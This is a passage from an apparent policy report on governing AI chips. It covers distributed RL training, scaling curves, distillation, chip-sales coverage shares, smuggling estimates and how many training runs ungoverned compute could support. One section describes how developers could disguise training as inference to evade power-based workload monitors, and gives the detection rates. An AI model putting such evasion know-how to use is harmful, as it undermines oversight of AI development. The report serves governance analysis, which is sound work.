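A governance mechanism that covered the central cluster but none of the contributors' machines would reach about 18% of the run's compute. Whoever controlled the mechanism could still stop the run, because no other machines computed updates, so the coverage share understates the mechanism's leverage. But a developer could move the updates to another cluster, which need not be large, since INTELLECT-3 used only 128 H200s for its updates.

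### The runs that followed

Prime Intellect went back to a single site for INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model that Senghaas and colleagues trained over two months on one cluster of 512 H200s. It scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6 for the version that the original developer, Z.ai, had made from the same pretrained model. The return to one site suggests that training on scattered machines is workable but not preferred, at least for a company that can rent 512 matching chips. Prime Intellect had announced no numbered successor by June 2026.

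Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did spread its rollouts in a larger run in 2026, when it trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The rollouts ran on three to four clusters around the world, according to Fireworks AI, which sells the service Cursor used. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of agents, compared with 47.3 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor also did further pretraining, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

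Distributing reinforcement learning across sites for a model of this size depends on sending only the weights that have changed. At the speed of INTELLECT-2's network, sending a full terabyte of weights would take nearly four hours. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a central trainer with rollouts on H100s, A100s and weaker L40s in several regions. It found that only about 1% of the weights change at each step. For a terabyte of weights, that is 10 GB, which would take little more than two minutes to send, plus some time to send the list of which weights changed.

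Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training spread over several clusters, as with Composer 2, from training that relies on community contributions, as with INTELLECT-2. They warn that both could make training harder to detect or shut down and help developers split their compute to stay below legal thresholds. They consider export controls relevant in both cases because developers still need chips.

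### How much more RL compute buys

The value of ungoverned inference chips for training depends on whether models keep improving as developers add RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied this over more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s. Its largest run took 100,000 hours, which by arithmetic speed is roughly a tenth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

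**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)**

Here *R* is the share of problems the model solves after *C* units of compute, *R₀* is the share it solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the early part of the largest run closely predicted its end. Different training methods had different ceilings.

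*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions for maths were reliable up to about twice the compute, but those for programming and planning were less reliable.

The two laws diverge as compute grows. Suppose *B* is 1 and a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours. At 20,000 chip-hours it reaches 47%. If it kept gaining the same amount per doubling, it would reach 62% at 100,000 chip-hours and 69% at 200,000. On the S-shaped curve, it would reach only 56% and 58%.

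If the S-shaped curve holds, a developer with many H20s eventually gains little from adding more, unless it finds a better method or starts from a better model. Adding chips keeps improving the model if the gain per doubling stays constant. The evidence favours a ceiling for any one method, but methods are still improving, so a regulator could not safely assume that extra inference chips no longer matter.

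### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also save a model's output and train a different model on it. Text that a model generates for this purpose is called synthetic data, and training a student model to imitate a stronger teacher is called distillation. In both cases, chips that are good at serving models produce the training material.

Before RL, for example, Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on about 217 billion tokens, largely from public datasets with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second per chip, 1,000 chips could generate that many tokens in two and a half days.

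Distillation can transfer much of a teacher model's ability. Jaghouar and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The distilled model scored 69.9 on AIME 2024, compared with 78.6 for DeepSeek-R1.

Generating synthetic data demands even less of the hardware than generating rollouts, because the chips need no updated weights and no connection to the training cluster. Prime Intellect organised one project that produced two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and a second in which contributors generated four million. Senghaas and colleagues then drew heavily on the second set for INTELLECT-3's programming tasks. Once the traces existed, they could be used for training regardless of where the contributors' chips were or whether a mechanism governed them.

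### Which stage should governance target?

O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware mechanisms should target frontier development. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so governing them is more practical than governing every startup and university that uses AI chips. Their argument concerns large training runs in general, but it fits pretraining best, because pretraining needs many fast chips with fast links. The runs described above add some support, since all of them started from a pretrained model and INTELLECT-2 improved its starting model only slightly.

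On this view, dangerous capabilities depend on pretraining, so training-relevant compute is the right denominator. The best reply is that many pretrained models are already openly available. Prime Intellect and Cursor did not have to pretrain their own models because they could download strong ones for free. Governing pretraining can limit who builds something better than the best open model, but it has little effect on what people do with models already released.

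In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues, as Somala and IFP did, that capability increasingly comes from what happens after training. Software can also turn a modest model into a capable agent. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each answer. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, so the presumption would not apply to the model trained with 10²⁴.

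Such thresholds do not cover inference after release, but the EU AI Act already treats some inference as training, because a recital counts synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute. Ansari's description of the thresholds as not covering inference is therefore too broad.

In a 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished extra inference during deployment from extra inference inside a developer's training programme. He argued that scaling up inference during deployment would undermine governance based on training-compute thresholds, and that it would reduce the impact of the first human-level models because each would be expensive to run. He thought the effects of scaling up inference during training were harder to predict and could include a form of self-improvement in which a model's extended reasoning is used to train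 its successor.

The amount of compute agents need is the strongest reason to count serving capacity. AgentPerf measured 57.5 agents per GB300, and at that rate 100,000 chips could run 5.75 million agents. If each agent had to make 100 attempts in parallel to work well enough, the same chips could run only 57,500. Two countries with identical models could then have very different numbers of working agents, and a count of pretraining capacity might not show the difference.

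The best counterargument is that inference is much harder to govern. Ansari found that 15 of 20 inference-time mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, but rated none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that several organisations can run the same agent in parallel, or store partial results for another agent to use, so none of them has to cross a threshold.

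That objection is stronger against a legal limit on each user's inference than against an inference denominator, because splitting a job among ten companies doesn't reduce the number of chips it takes. A government could reasonably decide that it can't regulate inference directly and still want to know how much inference capacity lies outside its control.

Pretraining capacity is the more useful count for judging who could build a model better than today's best, while serving capacity is more useful for estimating how many agents someone could run. RL needs a modest number of training chips and a larger number of chips that can generate text, so neither count alone covers it.

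### Why observed use cannot sort the chips

A regulator that sorted chips by observed use would not have to choose a weight, and classifiers have improved since the tests with cooperative cloud providers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and took five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy across 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights.

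They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A detector that had not been trained on a given disguise still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed long stretches of inference with updates to a small set of added weights. The detector caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule to flag the dip in power. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

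These are strong results for a single chip, but an inspector would need physical access to attach the probe. The alternative is to rely on the chip's own readings, but the operator's software reports these and could falsify them. In a 2026 study of such readings by Rahman and Tajdari, the detection rate for the disguise that was hardest to detect was only 42.6%.

RL causes a different problem, because the chips that generate rollouts never update any weights. The training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning, not RL. In Alibaba's production run, a perfect classifier would correctly label 83% of the chips as doing inference, and so miss that they were part of a training run.

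Monitoring a whole site has the same weakness. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre as having one dominant workload, either training or inference, alongside smaller training jobs. A site that only generates rollouts for updates computed elsewhere would look like an inference site. Weight transfers might reveal the difference, because rollout chips receive new weights after every step, whereas a service for users may keep the same model for weeks. But if only 1% of the weights change, the transfers are small and easier to hide. Ansari also warns that classification may get harder as training and inference become more alike.

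Even a correct label can be out of date within hours. Cursor uses one pool of chips to serve its users and to train its models. Federico Cassano, a researcher at the company, said in a statement published by Fireworks AI, "When we have low prod traffic we scale up RL." Suppose a company with 10,000 chips needs 8,000 of them for its users at noon and 3,000 at midnight, and uses the rest for RL. An inspector would find 2,000 chips used for training at noon and 7,000 at midnight. If the company stopped serving its users, it could use all 10,000 for training.

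## Counting the world's chips several ways

A regulator can't reliably sort the world's chips between training and inference by observing their use, so it has to count what they could do. Epoch AI's sales data make this possible for most of them. By late 2025 the five largest designers had sold about 20.7 million AI chips. Together these had the arithmetic speed of 18.1 million H100s, the memory bandwidth of 20.9 million and the memory capacity of 25.4 million. Chips made for the Chinese market accounted for 6% of the arithmetic speed but 14% of the bandwidth.

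### The sales data

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. It converts every chip to H100-equivalents based on the chip's peak speed at dense 8-bit arithmetic.

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch has to infer them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that for Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides revenue by an estimated price per chip. For Amazon, Epoch starts from two sites that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2s, Amazon's own AI chip. It assumes that these are about half of the total, which gives 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

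Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) outside China. The model of You and colleagues gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, so it probably undercounts the newest chips.

The table uses the quarterly figures that Epoch AI released in January 2026. They run to autumn 2025 for Nvidia, Google and AMD, and to the end of 2025 for Amazon and Huawei. The memory figures come from the manufacturers' specifications.

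| Chip | Sold (millions) | 8-bit arithmetic, in H100s | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Epoch's agentic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB | |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.13 | 1 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 0.04 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.18 | 1 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB | |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.60 | 2.5 | 8.0 TB/s | 192 GB | |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 8.0 TB/s | 288 GB | 1 in a rack of 72 |
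| Google TPU v5e | 2.36 | 0.20 | 0.8 TB/s | 16 GB | |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.26 | 0.93 | 1.6 TB/s | 32 GB | |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 0.08 | 2.3 | 7.4 TB/s | 192 GB | |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.50 | 0.67 | 2.9 TB/s | 96 GB | |
| AMD MI300X | 0.50 | 1.3 | 5.3 TB/s | 192 GB | |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C (average) | 1.25 | 0.57 | 2.4 TB/s | 97 GB | |

The totals also cover about 2.5 million chips of other types, such as the H800, the TPU v5p and Amazon's first Trainium.

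Epoch combines the H100 and H200 because Nvidia doesn't report them separately. The table assumes that those sold before July 2024 were all H100s and those sold since were all H200s, because one analyst predicted that the H200 would make up most sales from then on. It also assumes that every A100 was the 80 GB version, although Nvidia sold a 40 GB version too.

Epoch AI reports that by July 2026 Nvidia had recognised no sales of Rubin, the B300's successor, so the B300 was still the newest Nvidia chip in the sales record.

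### Two hypothetical mechanisms

Suppose there are two imaginary mechanisms, both of which work perfectly and have not been disabled by any owner. The first is in every US-designed AI chip sold from 1 January 2025, whoever bought it. The second is only in Nvidia's Blackwell chips and later generations. The start date is set at 2025 so that many chips were sold before it and many after.

Nobody appears to have published a coverage figure that applies several weights to the same mechanism. Li's finding that agentic capacity grew faster than 8-bit compute comes closest, but it concerns growth rather than coverage. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a different kind of coverage share. Its satellite and records research now covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, but it reports only that one figure. The percentages below are therefore original calculations from the sales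 data and specifications above.

| Denominator | World total | US-designed chips sold from 2025 | Blackwell and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 20.7 million | 40% | 12% |
| Arithmetic speed | 18.1 million H100s | 59% | 35% |
| Memory bandwidth | 20.9 million H100s | 52% | 29% |
| Memory capacity | 25.4 million H100s | 51% | 28% |
| Modelled agentic capacity | See below | 64–78% | 41–73% |

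For example, the Blackwell chips have the arithmetic speed of 6.4 million H100s, which is 35% of 18.1 million. Their bandwidth equals that of 6.1 million H100s, which is 29% of 20.9 million.

Measuring chips by memory instead of arithmetic lowers both shares by about seven percentage points. Individual chips differ much more than this, but a world total averages over chips of every kind. The H20, for example, has eight times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the H100 but makes up only 7% of the chips. The choice of mechanism matters more, since the broad one covers 23 or 24 percentage points more than the narrow one, whichever specification is used.

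Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are not old designs, make up half of what the Blackwell mechanism misses. They account for 28% of the world's arithmetic speed, and a rule written around Nvidia's product generations would never cover them.

The last row is a range because the index scores reported by Nexithon Technologies cover only Nvidia chips. The calculation puts every Blackwell chip in a rack of 72, which You and colleagues consider by far the most common arrangement, and scales its score by memory capacity. Older Nvidia chips get the H100's score per gigabyte. The two mechanisms cover 78% and 73% if chips from the other four companies also serve agents at the H100's rate per gigabyte, but 64% and 41% if they serve at the GB300's rate. The true figures are probably in between, since Google also links its chips into large groups. For the Blackwell mechanism, the uncertainty about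 these chips' rate changes the result more than any choice among the hardware specifications.

### The same mechanisms at the end of 2026

The stock has grown a lot since these figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, which implies that about 13 million were added in 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million.

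The number of chips outside the first mechanism would grow much more slowly. These chips consist of 6.7 million H100-equivalents of US-designed chips from before 2025, 0.7 million from Ascends sold in 2024 and 2025, and 0.9 million from Huawei's estimated output this year. The first mechanism's coverage would therefore reach about 84% by arithmetic. It would be about 78% by bandwidth if the chips added this year have the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth as Nvidia's. The Blackwell mechanism's coverage would reach about 60% by arithmetic.

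With sales growing this fast, delay greatly reduces a mechanism's coverage. If the same mechanism had started two years later, in January 2027, its coverage at this point would be zero.

### How much the result depends on the data

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | US-designed from 2025: arithmetic | Bandwidth | Blackwell: arithmetic | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 35% | 29% |
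| Owners have retired all chips sold in 2022 | 60% | 53% | 36% | 30% |
| Only chips sold by September 2025 are running | 56% | 49% | 35% | 28% |
| Only chips sold by June 2025 are running | 44% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Untracked, ungoverned chips add 10% to the stock | 54% | 47% | 32% | 26% |
| Nvidia sold 3 million Blackwell chips | 61% | 54% | 39% | 32% |

Deployment lag has the largest effect. A chip counts as sold when Nvidia delivers it, perhaps to a company that assembles servers, and installation can take months longer. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. A longer lag leaves out the newest chips, which are the ones a new mechanism covers, so a two-quarter lag lowers the first mechanism's calculated coverage by 15 percentage points. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said its installation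 time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, so the shorter lag looks more likely for large buyers.

Counting the omitted chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers would lower coverage, while counting new chips from small American companies would raise it for the first mechanism. The 10% in the table is a guess. It is harder to decide how to count gaming cards, because they have a lot of memory bandwidth for their price but most will never run a large model.

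Treating every H200 as an H100 would change the bandwidth shares by less than two percentage points. The unit counts are probably a larger source of error. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two, and Epoch is least confident about Amazon.

### The A100 and other older chips

Retirement has little effect on the totals, as the A100 shows. The A100 has 32% of an H100's arithmetic speed, 61% of its bandwidth and, in the 80 GB version, the same memory capacity. Nvidia sold about 1.02 million A100s from 2022 on, including the A800, a version for China. These chips make up 1.8% of the world's arithmetic speed, 3.0% of its bandwidth and 4.0% of its memory capacity. Their share of memory capacity is more than twice their share of arithmetic speed, but both shares are small.

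Because sales grew so fast, the chips sold in 2022 and 2023, including more than 900,000 H100s, together make up only about 9% of the stock on each of the three measures. The data leave out A100s sold between June 2020, when Nvidia first shipped the chip, and the start of 2022.

The lifespan of such chips is uncertain, but You et al. think it is typically between three and six years. Owners would already have scrapped A100s from early 2022 if the chips lasted three years, but would keep them in service until 2028 if they lasted six.

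Some evidence suggests that people still use A100s. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts how often research papers mention each chip. It found 15,327 mentions of the A100, almost unchanged from the year before and well above the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100, the generation before the A100, fell by 34%. These counts show that the A100 remains common in research. They don't show that companies still serve users on it, because papers come largely from universities and appear months after the work.

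At the maximum power ratings in Epoch AI's data (400 watts for an A100, 700 for an H100 and 1,400 for a B300), an A100 uses 1.8 times as much power as an H100 for the same arithmetic speed, and 2.3 times as much as a B300. For the same memory bandwidth, it uses slightly less than an H100 and only 12% more than a B300. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed and generating text mainly on memory bandwidth, so an owner short of power would stop training on A100s long before it stopped generating text on them.

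Rental prices suggest that the H100 is far from obsolete too. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, lists an H100 at $2.00 an hour, a B200 at $4.00 and a GB200 at $8.00. If customers valued chips by Epoch's agentic index, a GB200 should rent for much more than four times the price of an H100. Many customers evidently have other work to do, or can't get the newer chips. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which gives owners a reason to keep old chips running.

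### China's share, by owner and by location

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, and they differ partly because they count different things.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so an H100 in Malaysia that serves a Chinese developer counts as the cloud company's.

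Epoch's chip imports explorer, described in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, counts by location. From customs records and domestic production, it estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Unlike the first count, this one includes foreign-owned chips in China. Customs records can also include chips that reached China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

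The highest figure comes from a count of known computing clusters. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 China had 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance and the United States about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. But the American data is also incomplete, so China's true share could be higher or lower than 15%.

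All three shares are based on arithmetic speed. China's share more than doubles when measured by memory instead. The next table, also an original calculation, totals the chips made for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20) and Huawei's Ascends. It excludes the A100s that China bought before export controls.

| Measure | Share sold for China | With 450,000 smuggled H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 14% | 17% |
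| Arithmetic speed | 6% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 14% | 16% |
| Memory capacity | 14% | 16% |

The H20 accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI says that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China. That is true of arithmetic speed, but the Nvidia chips in this count still have more than twice the combined memory bandwidth of the Ascends. Export controls have therefore limited China's capacity to train models much more than its capacity to run them.

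The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the United States, so its mechanism could cover at most 28% of the world's chip stock. That share is smaller if the chips China makes for itself are also excluded.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The figure of 450,000 is one estimate of the advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes this as one to two cutting-edge AI supercomputers' worth of compute. Other estimates are lower but cover less. Grunewald and Fist earlier estimated over 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024 alone. The Malaysian trade gap of about $3 billion would buy some 90,000 H100s, at about $35,000 each in a server. These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some chips twice.

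Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. That is a minimum, and he said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the total remains hidden. The true number would be twice the known one in the first case and ten times the known one in the second.

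If all 450,000 smuggled chips were H100s, China's calculated share would rise from 6% to about 9%, close to Epoch's location-based estimate. If they were B200s, it would reach 12%. The world total would stay the same in both cases because Nvidia's sales already include these chips, and smuggling changes only which country they are counted in.

Feldgoise and his colleagues reviewed five kinds of check and concluded that only two, physical inspections and timed signals to trusted servers, are currently good enough for regulators to accept.

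### How much the frontier developers use

A regulator might not need to reach every chip if a few developers used most of them. They don't yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
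| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. That is 31% of the compute sold by then, 38% of the compute running if chips took one quarter after sale to come into use, or 51% if they took two. A mechanism that governed only these five developers would therefore have missed about half the world's compute or more. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems for advertising and video, and other work.

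OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute is probably rising. Epoch AI calculates that if they held 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's stock, they would hold about 80% within five years.

Ownership is more concentrated than use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Rules for those five would have covered more arithmetic speed than either hypothetical mechanism, and would have applied to their existing chips immediately. But they would have left out nearly all smuggled chips.

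### What the remainder could train

A coverage share of 99% sounds close to complete. Whether it is depends on how much compute a dangerous training run needs. The number of chips follows from the size of the run:

**Chips needed = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)**

A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, at 989.5 trillion operations per second, 40% utilisation and 90 days (7.8 million seconds), needs about 32,500 chips. That is 0.16% of a stock of 20 million. Pools of ungoverned chips that look small as percentages could hold several such runs at once:

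| Ungoverned pool | Arithmetic, in H100s | Runs of 10²⁶ operations at once |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the Blackwell mechanism | 11.7 million | 359 |
| Everything outside the mechanism on US-designed chips | 7.4 million | 228 |
| Huawei's Ascends sold in 2024 and 2025 | 0.71 million | 22 |
| 450,000 smuggled H100s | 0.45 million | 14 |
| A100s and A800s sold since 2022 | 0.32 million | 10 |
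| 1% of a stock of 20 million | 0.20 million | 6 |

To leave too little for even one run, a mechanism would have to cover more than 99.8% of the stock.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 162,000 H100s would take 90 days to complete. A 1% remainder could just complete one run of that size. But many leading models needed far less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders have usually overestimated these models' training compute.

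If that holds for other developers, a remainder of a given size is more dangerous than it seemed when people expected frontier runs to keep growing. The stock is also growing, so 1% of it is enough for more runs each year. With a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, 1% would be enough for 16 runs.

These counts overstate the danger in one way, by treating each pool as a single cluster. Pretraining needs fast links between chips, but the world's A100s are spread across thousands of places under many owners. Still, Epoch AI records that one site, Colossus 1, reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents could support two of the smaller runs.

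Building a frontier model also takes more than a final training run. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final runs. Anthropic's end-2025 fleet could in principle have completed 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days, so the company clearly had other uses for it. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer with 32,500 hidden chips could copy a known method but would struggle to discover a better one.

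### What the remainder could serve

Serving has no comparable threshold. Once a developer finishes one training run, it has the whole model and can copy it for free, but running twice as many agents takes roughly twice the serving capacity. The percentage itself therefore matters for serving, because an owner with 1% of the world's capacity can run about 1% of the world's agents, even if its model is as good as anyone's.

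Even 200,000 H100-equivalents could still serve many people. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, used roughly half of its compute that year to serve around a billion users. At that rate, 200,000 would serve more than 200 million people. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and because agents need much more compute than brief chats.

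The number of agents the 1% could run depends on which chips it contains. At the rates AgentPerf measured, 200,000 H200s could run 280,000 agents. About 79,000 GB300s have the same total arithmetic speed but could run 4.5 million agents. Either set of chips could support the same six training runs.
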